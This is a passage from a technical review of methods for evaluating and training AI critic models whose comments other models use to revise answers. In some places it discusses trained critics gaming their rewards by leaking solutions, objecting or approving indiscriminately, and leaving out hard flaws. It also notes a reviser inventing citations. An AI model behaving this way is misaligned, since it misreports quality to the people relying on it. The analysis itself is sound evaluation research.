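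The gain over no critique is a better test. A ceiling shrinks this gain and the difference between critics by the same proportion. If both are small, the reviser may be obscuring a real difference. If the gain is large but the difference is small, the critics are probably about equally useful to that reviser. In program optimisation, the smallest critic added 9 to 11 points. If it also scored lowest of the six, the best critic added about 13 to 15 points, or roughly 1.4 times as much.

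By the same arithmetic, the best critic would have added nearly twice as much as the smallest in meeting planning, and at least two and a half times as much in summarising news. These ratios are rough because each gain is an average over six setups, only one of which appears in the critic sweep. Still, Yang, Harris and colleagues' conclusion that performance is "highly insensitive" to critic size holds better when the effect of critic size is compared with the reviser's effect than when it is compared with the gain from critiques.

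### Similar critiques or unused ones

Yang, Harris and colleagues consider whether critic size had a small effect because the critiques were similar in quality or because the reviser did not use the better ones. To test the first explanation, they had people grade samples of 50 critiques from the smallest and largest Qwen3 critics on a five-point scale. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the smallest critic's comments and 70% of the largest critic's were not misleading.

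These samples are too small to show that the critics were equally good. If each percentage comes from 50 critiques, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from 12 points in the small critic's favour to 24 in the large critic's.

"Not misleading" also covers both complete and partial critiques. In one example, a plan gives Ronald a 60-minute meeting when he needs 75 minutes, and schedules Nancy before she is available. The small critic's critique covered only Ronald's problem, while the large critic's covered both. Graders scored the critiques 4 and 5 out of 5, respectively. But a meeting plan counts as correct only if it satisfies every constraint, so a reviser that fixed only the problem in the small critic's critique would have failed.

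Yang, Harris and colleagues found that the larger critic's main advantage was this kind of completeness. Since the scores rose only modestly, they infer that the reviser didn't always use the extra information, and they think both explanations are partly true. Kim and colleagues' writing experiments also suggest that similar critiques can't be the whole explanation, because the judge rated the larger critics' comments higher but the revisions hardly improved.

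The reviser may also not have needed the extra information. A 32-billion-parameter model rearranging Ronald's meeting might notice Nancy's problem by itself. The scores don't show whether the reviser ignored the second complaint or would have fixed the problem anyway. An experimenter could check by listing the errors that only the larger critic reported and seeing whether they remain in the revisions. The reviser didn't use the information if the errors remain after the larger critic's comments, and it didn't need the information if they disappear whichever critic's comments it received.

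### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Whether a strong or a weak reviser benefits more from feedback can depend on how the experimenter measures the gain. The user-feedback study also tested its two revisers on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. The table shows how often the revision resolved the complaint and three measures of the gain calculated from those rates.

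| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without seeing the feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Resolved with the feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Gain in points | 19 | 27 |
| Gain as a share of remaining failures | 63% | 36% |
| Factor by which the odds of success rose | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Qwen3-8B gained 27 of a possible 74 points, and Gemini gained 19 of a possible 30. The researchers conclude from the larger point gain that smaller models benefit more, but measured by the odds of success, the two benefited about equally. The success rates are also uncertain, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the judge model on these conversations. Some users said only that an answer was wrong, which gave the judge little to check a correction against.

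Points are the natural measure of how many more answers a critique will fix. The share of remaining failures is more useful for comparing critics across revisers when some revisers are near a ceiling. If a reviser fixes every flaw that a critique identifies (*e* = 1), its net critique gain is *d*(1 − *u*). Dividing by 1 − *u*, the share of answers it fails unaided, leaves *d*, the critic's accuracy.

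In the first section's example, critic A's lead on this scale is 20 points with the strong reviser and 22.5 with the middling one, instead of 3 and 18. With the weak reviser it is still only about 3, because the measure doesn't correct for a low *e*. Correcting for both *u* and *e* requires dividing by (*e* − *u*).

Expressing the effect as a change in odds doesn't restore lost precision. In the experiment with altered answers, giving the correction instead of only saying that the answer was wrong multiplied the odds of a fix by 2.5 for Gemini and 2.9 for Qwen3-8B. Although these effects are similar, detecting them without pairing would take about 300 answers per condition with Gemini and about 70 with Qwen3-8B.

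The scoring method can also hide differences. The researchers had a judge compare the revisions made with and without feedback but didn't tell it what the flaw was, and it often preferred the revision that still contained the flaw. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the flaw, the judge chose it 81% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 55% for Gemini. The researchers suggest that the flaws Gemini could not fix by itself were also hard for the judge, a stronger Gemini model, to notice. With a strong reviser, the experimenter should therefore ask the judge whether the specific flaw is gone instead of which answer is better.

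### Gaps between revisers with and without feedback

*Seq@K* also measured the gap between the best and worst models with and without feedback. On AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions, the gap shrank from 33.3 points with five fresh attempts to 6.7 with feedback. On two coding tests it grew, from 10.8 to 51.7 on HumanEval Pro and from 18.5 to 31.1 on MBPP Pro, though the MBPP Pro increase could be due to chance.

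On AdvancedIF, the feedback listed the verdict on every grading criterion. All seven models then solved at least 93% of the 30 tasks, and four solved all of them, so the models' scores differed by at most two tasks. This ceiling makes it hard to compare revisers, but it may still be possible to compare critics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 50% of the tasks with fresh attempts and 100% with feedback, so a critic that found only some of the failed criteria would probably lead to a score in between.

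On HumanEval Pro, models received either a bare failure notice or details of the failed tests, including the expected output. If we treat the notice as feedback from a poor critic and the details as feedback from a good one, the results show how sensitive each reviser is to critique quality.

| Reviser | Solved with a bare failure notice | Solved with test details | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
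| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 97.5% | 35.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 89.2% | 55.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.5% | 57.5% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 45.8% | 13.3 points |

Sonnet had the best final score, but Gemini showed the difference between the two kinds of feedback most clearly because it solved far fewer tasks with the bare notice. Qwen3 Coder Flash was closest to a floor, with 48% of its revisions across the two coding tests identical to the program that had just failed. These differences are imprecise because there were only 40 tasks and each model revised its own programs, but they show why the best reviser isn't always the best one for comparing critics.

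### A pilot for choosing revisers and tasks

The experimenter first sets aside some flawed answers for a pilot and keeps them out of the main experiment. Each candidate reviser revises them once without a critique, to estimate *u*, and once with oracle feedback in the critics' style, to estimate *e*. Fifty answers are enough to reject unsuitable revisers. For a reviser like the middling one in the first section, the estimate of *e* − *u* would be 60 points with a standard error of about 8, clearly different from the 10 points of the weak and strong ones. Choosing between two good candidates requires a larger pilot.

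A model's performance without feedback is a poor substitute for this test. *Seq@K* used ten HumanEval Pro tasks to choose the best of four models, then measured the chosen model's success with feedback on separate tasks. Choosing by five fresh attempts gave a model that solved 70.8% of the separate tasks on average, while choosing by three attempts with feedback gave one that solved 96.8%. The goal there was to find the most successful model, whereas an experimenter comparing critics wants a large *e* − *u*, but both depend on how a model responds to feedback.

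The main experiment has to detect a difference in fix rate equal to *e* − *u* times the smallest difference in *d* that matters. For example, if the experiment should distinguish critics that find 80% and 65% of flaws, and the reviser's *e* − *u* is 60 points, it has to detect a 9-point difference in fix rate. The sample-size formula then gives the number of answers needed. If that number is too high, the experimenter can change the reviser or the tasks.

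Tasks should be dropped if every candidate reviser fixes their answers unaided, or if none fixes them even with oracle feedback. Suppose the strong reviser always fixes 80% of the flawed answers unaided and never fixes another 4%. For its overall *u* to be 85% and its overall *e* 95%, its *u* must be about 31% and its *e* about 94% on the remaining 16%. On those answers, critic A leads critic B by almost 19 points instead of 3, and an unpaired test needs only 86 answers per critic. Finding 86 such answers would require screening about 540 flawed answers. A paired test would have ignored the dropped answers anyway, so dropping them mainly reduces the number of critiques and revisions needed.

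Selecting tasks by their results can bias the experiment in several ways:

- A reviser may fail on an answer once by bad luck and fix it the next time. The experimenter should try each answer several times before dropping or keeping it, and run the no-critique control again on the answers that remain.
- If the experimenter keeps answers because one reviser fixed them only with feedback, new revisions by that reviser will probably show a smaller gain. The main experiment should not reuse the pilot's revisions.
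- The critics under test should play no part in the selection. Dropping answers that one critic's comments failed to fix would favour that critic.
- Answers that every reviser fixes unaided are the ones that a misleading critique can spoil. The experimenter should keep a random sample of them to measure this damage.

Defective tasks are another risk, because they can look ideal. In 15 of the 100 coding tasks in *Seq@K*, the tests called a function that the instructions never named. A model could pass only by guessing the name or learning it from the feedback, so such a task could have a *u* near zero and a high *e*. *Seq@K* excluded these tasks from its main coding comparisons. An experimenter should read the tasks that models solve only with feedback and check that the feedback corrects a real mistake.

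It is safer to adjust difficulty using a visible feature of the tasks, such as size. Yang, Harris and colleagues limited the meeting problems to five people and the puzzles to ten cells because even their largest model did poorly on harder ones. This rule avoids a floor effect without selecting answers on which a reviser happened to be lucky or unlucky.

The experimenter should report how many answers were dropped and why, since the results apply only to the answers that remain. If a critique could neither help nor harm the dropped answers, a critic's lead on the original set is its lead on the remaining answers multiplied by the share of answers kept. In the example above, a 19-point lead on 16% of the answers works out to the original 3-point lead.

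The experimenter should also report results for at least two revisers, including each reviser's *u*, *e*, and fix rate with every critic. The second reviser should differ from the first in family or ability, and both need an *e* − *u* large enough to separate the critics. If the two revisers then rank the critics differently, readers can see that neither ranking comes from a ceiling or floor effect.

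## Training a critic on a reviser's results

Researchers also use revised answers to train critics. In reinforcement learning, a critic writes comments, each comment receives a numerical reward, and training makes comments like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward is the score of the revised answer, the critic is rewarded for improvements the reviser would have made alone. It also learns to write comments that work for that reviser, which may not be the ones that would help another reader.

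### A small critic for GPT-3

An early example is *RL4F*, which trained a critic with about 770 million parameters to write comments for an unchanged GPT-3. The reward was the similarity between GPT-3's revised output and a reference answer. One task was alphabetizing lists of words.

| Feedback given to GPT-3 | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (initial answers) | 63.7% |
| Critic trained only to imitate example critiques | 38.9% |
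| Same critic after training on GPT-3's revisions | 66.1% |
| The fixed instruction "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Reference critiques | 75.9% |

The imitating critic had learned from artificially scrambled lists, whose errors were unlike GPT-3's, and its comments misled GPT-3. Training the critic on the revisions raised accuracy by 27 points. But it ended only 0.2 points ahead of the fixed instruction, or about two lists in a test set of 1,000, so most of what it learned was to stop misleading GPT-3. The critic helped more on a second task, planning everyday activities, where it scored 22.1 on a measure of word overlap, compared with 15.8 for the fixed instruction and 40.7 for critiques written by people.

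### What comparing critiques cancels

In the fix-rate formula, a critique that identifies the flaw receives an average reward of *e*, and one that misses it receives an average of *u*. If *u* is high, useless comments also receive high rewards. How much this harms the critic depends on how training uses the rewards. One simple method keeps every critique that was followed by a correct revision and trains the critic to imitate it. With the first section's strong reviser, which fixes 85% of flaws unaided, 85% of useless comments would pass this filter.

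Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids much of this problem. The critic writes several critiques of one initial answer, and the same reviser revises the answer after reading each. Training then compares each critique's reward with the group's average. In the invented example below, the reviser would fix the answer 40% of the time without a critique.

| Critique | Fix rate | Difference from the group average (45%) |
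|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to act on | 80% | +35 points |
| Correct but too demanding for this reviser | 45% | 0 |
| Misses the flaw | 40% | −5 points |
| Misleading | 15% | −30 points |

If the answer had been easier to repair and every fix rate had been 10 points higher, the average would also have been 10 points higher, and the last column would not have changed. The comparison therefore cancels the effect of anything that helps the reviser equally after every critique, such as an easy question or a second look.

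The comparison doesn't correct for the reviser's difficulty with particular critiques. The second critique in the table is correct but gets no credit because this reviser can rarely carry it out. The comparison can also reward answer leakage, since a critique that contains the solution would score higher than the others.

The group average also differs from the result without a critique. Suppose the reviser fixes 70% of flaws alone, but only 60%, 55%, 50% and 45% when given each of four critiques. Training will favour the first critique because its result is above the group average of 52.5%, although it does harm. A trained critic therefore still needs testing against a no-critique control.

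Chance remains as well. Suppose the strong reviser revises once after each of four useless comments. In about 48% of such groups, some revisions will succeed and others will fail, and training will favour the lucky comments. These errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning. GRPO can make them worse because it also divides by the spread of the rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

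Dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation makes rewards of 7, 7, 7 and 8 push the critic as hard as rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 9. If critiques hardly affect the reviser, most differences within a group are noise, and the division gives them as much weight as real ones.

### Rewarding the share of better revisions

Yu and colleagues cancel the shared part of the reward in another way. Their Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization gives each critique a utility, the share of its five revisions that a judge model prefers to the initial answer, with ties counting half. Training then aims for

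log(new probability of critique / old probability) = utility / β − log *Z*

where *Z* is the average of exp(utility / β) over the four critiques of that answer, and β is 0.1. Suppose the utilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. The targets are to make the first critique 3.4 times as likely, the second about half as likely, and the others about a sixteenth as likely. Adding 0.1 to every utility would raise both terms on the right by 1, so the targets would stay the same.

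To test the revision reward, Yu and colleagues trained the same five critic models on a judge's preferences between critiques instead, using the same number of judge decisions. Average utility, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 72.6 when models revised without a critique, 72.3 to 74.2 with the preference-trained critics, and 78.8 to 84.3 with the revision-trained critics. Since both groups of critics started from the same models, this is good evidence that the revision reward taught the critics something useful to these revisers.

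The revision-trained critics may have learned partly to ask for things the reviser could do. In one example, a preference-trained critic suggested citing academic studies, and the reviser invented some. Human evaluators found that the revision-trained critics more often gave clear, feasible steps, while the preference-trained critics gave fuller analysis but vaguer suggestions.

### Adding a reward for correct verdicts

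*Critique-RL* found that rewards based only on revisions produced critics that were either too cautious or too aggressive. It tried three rewards on GSM8K:

- The first was 1 if the revised answer was correct and 0 otherwise.
- The second was the revised answer's correctness minus the initial answer's.
- The third was 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a correct one and 0 for ending with a wrong one.

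With the first two, the critics protected correct answers but repaired too few wrong ones. The third led to more repairs, but also to more correct answers becoming wrong. Subtracting the initial score does not change the ranking of critiques of the same answer.

A rough calculation suggests why the third reward encouraged objections. Suppose an objection is as likely to repair a wrong answer as to ruin a correct one. Under the first reward, objecting raises the expected reward only if the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the third, it does so whenever the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds one in six, because the penalty for ruining a correct answer is only 0.2. If two-thirds of the initial answers are correct, a critic that can't tell which ones are wrong scores highest on average by approving everything under the first reward and objecting to everything under the third.

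*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages and keeps the reviser frozen. In the first stage, the reward is 1 if the critic correctly judges whether the initial answer is right. In the second, it is

reward = correctness of revised answer + 0.2 × correctness of verdict

with a penalty for drifting far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 3-billion-parameter models as critic and reviser. In the last column, an outside checker identified the wrong answers, so the critic's verdict no longer mattered.

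| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Correct verdicts | Accuracy after revision, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% | 48.4% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | not given |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | not given |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 53.3% |

The critic trained in both stages led the imitating critic by 4.4 points without the checker and 4.9 with it. Better verdicts therefore can't explain the whole lead, and the comments themselves must have helped this reviser more, which they could have done by diagnosing errors or by giving away solutions. The results for critics trained in only one stage are harder to interpret, because each stage lasted 500 training steps and dropping one may also have halved the training.

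Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, also reward both abilities:

reward = correctness of verdict + λ × share of correct revisions

The second term applies only if the initial answer was wrong and the critic rejected it. The reviser makes eight revisions per critique, which reduces the noise. But a critic that rejects a wrong answer is rewarded for all the reviser's later successes, including those that a second attempt would have produced without the critique. Training may therefore favour rejection when the critic is unsure. If λ is 1 and the reviser repairs half of the rejected wrong answers, rejection has the higher expected reward when the answer has more than a 40% chance of being wrong. With the verdict reward alone, the threshold is 50%.

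An ablation with Qwen2.5-14B as both critic and reviser shows how much the revision reward added. The table gives accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic or revision | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
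| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points beyond the improvement from continuing with the verdict reward alone (fourth row). Without that row, it would seem to have added 2.7 to 4.3 points. A difference of one or two points is uncertain on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each.

With a stronger reviser, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, adding the revision reward changed accuracy by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points on the three sets. Nearly all of the critic's benefit to this reviser was already present before training on revisions began.

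The verdict reward can raise accuracy without making the comments more useful, because the reviser revises only the answers the critic rejects. An experimenter could test for this by keeping the trained critic's verdicts and replacing its comments with a bare failure notice. If accuracy stayed the same, training would have improved the critic's choice of which answers to send back, but not its comments.

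### Judging the critique and the revision together

For creative writing, Kim and colleagues designed a reward intended to trace improvement to the critique. A judge model receives the task, the initial answer, the critique and the revision. It scores whether the critique is valid, whether the reviser followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision stayed faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE, without using a fixed formula to combine the four scores. TAISCORE serves as the reward for training, which uses GRPO with four critiques per answer.

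Kim and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. The table shows how much Qwen3-8B improved its WritingBench answers with each critic's comments. The net gains exclude the 0.97 points it gained without a critique.

| Critic | Revision gain | Net critique gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| 8B critic rewarded for critique quality alone | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| 8B critic rewarded when the judge preferred the revision | 2.11 | 1.14 |
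| 8B critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 2.78 | 1.81 |

TAISCORE did best, but the comparison doesn't show that it did so because it traced the improvement. The revision-preference reward had only three values (better, equal or worse), so critiques in a group of four would often have tied. TAISCORE's ten-point scale can separate more of them. A finer scale isn't enough, since the critique-quality reward also used one and did worst. A fairer test would score the improvement alone on a ten-point scale. Removing one criterion at a time would also show whether uptake matters more than, say, validity.

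A critic could also score well on TAISCORE by asking for improvements that the reviser would make anyway, because the judge doesn't see what the reviser would have changed without the critique. Comparing only the revisions' scores would give such a critique no advantage. An experimenter could look for this problem by having the judge check how many of the critic's requests appear in a revision made without a critique.

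The reward also depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 tasks. Among pairs of revisions that neither judge scored as a tie, it ranked 77.9% in the same order as the original judge. The rankings are therefore not specific to one judge, but the two models could share a bias.

### Critics trained for other revisers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a critic works best for the reviser it trained with. They trained three critics from the same Qwen3-8B starting point, one each for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each critic then commented on Qwen3-8B's answers, and Qwen3-8B revised them. A judge picked the revisions that were better than the initial answers, and the researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer those revisions. The scores below are for the answers Qwen3-8B wrote after this training, without a critic.

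| Critic trained for | Gain over the original answers | Score of Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 | 74.62 |

The matched critic led by 0.88 and 1.34 points. Both gaps are larger than the difference in gain between two rewards for training a matched critic, one of which, based on revision preferences, gave a gain of 3.30. The gaps are also large compared with this benchmark's standard deviations of about 0.1, although those come from repeating only the writing, not the training.

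The experiment doesn't show whether the matched critic adapted to the typical mistakes in Qwen3-8B's answers, to the way Qwen3-8B revises, or to both, because each critic was trained on answers written by its own reviser. Training all three critics on Qwen3-8B's answers, but with different revisers, would separate the two effects.

A critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B might also be worse for every reviser, because a weak reviser's results provide little training signal if it seldom uses good comments. To show that matching a critic to its reviser matters, the experimenter would need to test all three critics with all three target models. A matching effect would appear as an interaction, with each critic helping the model it was trained with more than expected from the critic's and the model's average results.

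Kim and colleagues got a higher score, 76.72, by alternately training the critic and Qwen3-8B for three rounds. They take this as evidence that a critic should adapt as its reviser changes. But Qwen3-8B also trained on fresh revisions in each round, which could have raised the score even if the critic hadn't changed.

Yu and colleagues test transfer more directly. They trained critics on revisions by four Llama models, then had the critics comment on answers by LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, which was not used in training. The table shows average utility.

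| Critic | Four familiar revisers, after training | LLaMA-3-70B, before training | LLaMA-3-70B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 78.3 | 81.5 | 92.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 79.0 | 82.9 | 93.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 83.1 | 79.4 | 89.1 |
| Auto-J-13B | 75.5 | 78.5 | 91.9 |
| UltraCM-13B | 75.9 | 71.4 | 90.3 |
| No critique | 68.9 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

Before the five critics were trained, the 70-billion-parameter reviser did worse with each of them than with no critic. After training, it did better with each of them than with no critic, by 1.6 to 6.1 points. The critics must have learned something that wasn't specific to the four familiar revisers. However, the new reviser was still a Llama model and revised its own answers, so the test is little evidence about other model families.

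LLaMA-3-8B was the best critic for the familiar revisers but the worst of the five for the new one. Overfitting may not explain this, because LLaMA-3-8B already trailed LLaMA-2-13B with the new reviser before training. Either way, a ranking based on the familiar revisers would have been misleading.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues also tried a trained critic with stronger models, including QwQ-32B. They discarded the solutions the critic judged wrong and chose the answer by a vote among the rest. With 32 solutions per problem, this raised QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 1.5 points over ordinary voting. The critic's verdicts were therefore useful on another model's solutions. QwQ never received the critic's comments, so the test can't show whether they would have helped it revise.

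### One reviser or many readers

If a developer runs one critic with one reviser, it makes sense to fit the critic to that reviser. The developer wants better final answers, and a good comment doesn't improve them if the reviser can't carry it out. Kim and colleagues defend this view, and their matching experiment gives it some support. However, the developer may have to retrain the critic whenever the reviser changes.

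A critic that serves many models or people should report a serious flaw even if some of them can't fix it. A critic trained with a weak reviser gets little reward for raising hard problems and may learn to leave them out. This wouldn't show in the revised answers, since the reviser couldn't have fixed those problems anyway, but a person relying on the critic wouldn't be told about them. Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts helps somewhat, because it still has to say that the answer is wrong, but it can do so without naming the right flaw.

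Training with several revisers could preserve more of these critiques. In the invented table of four critiques, suppose a second reviser fixes the answer 85% of the time after the demanding critique and matches the first reviser on the other three. Averaged over both revisers, the demanding critique's fix rate rises from 45% to 65%, so it is now 15 points above the group average instead of level with it. The experimenter could then test the critic with a reviser from another model family, and plant hard flaws in some answers to check that the critic still reports them after training.
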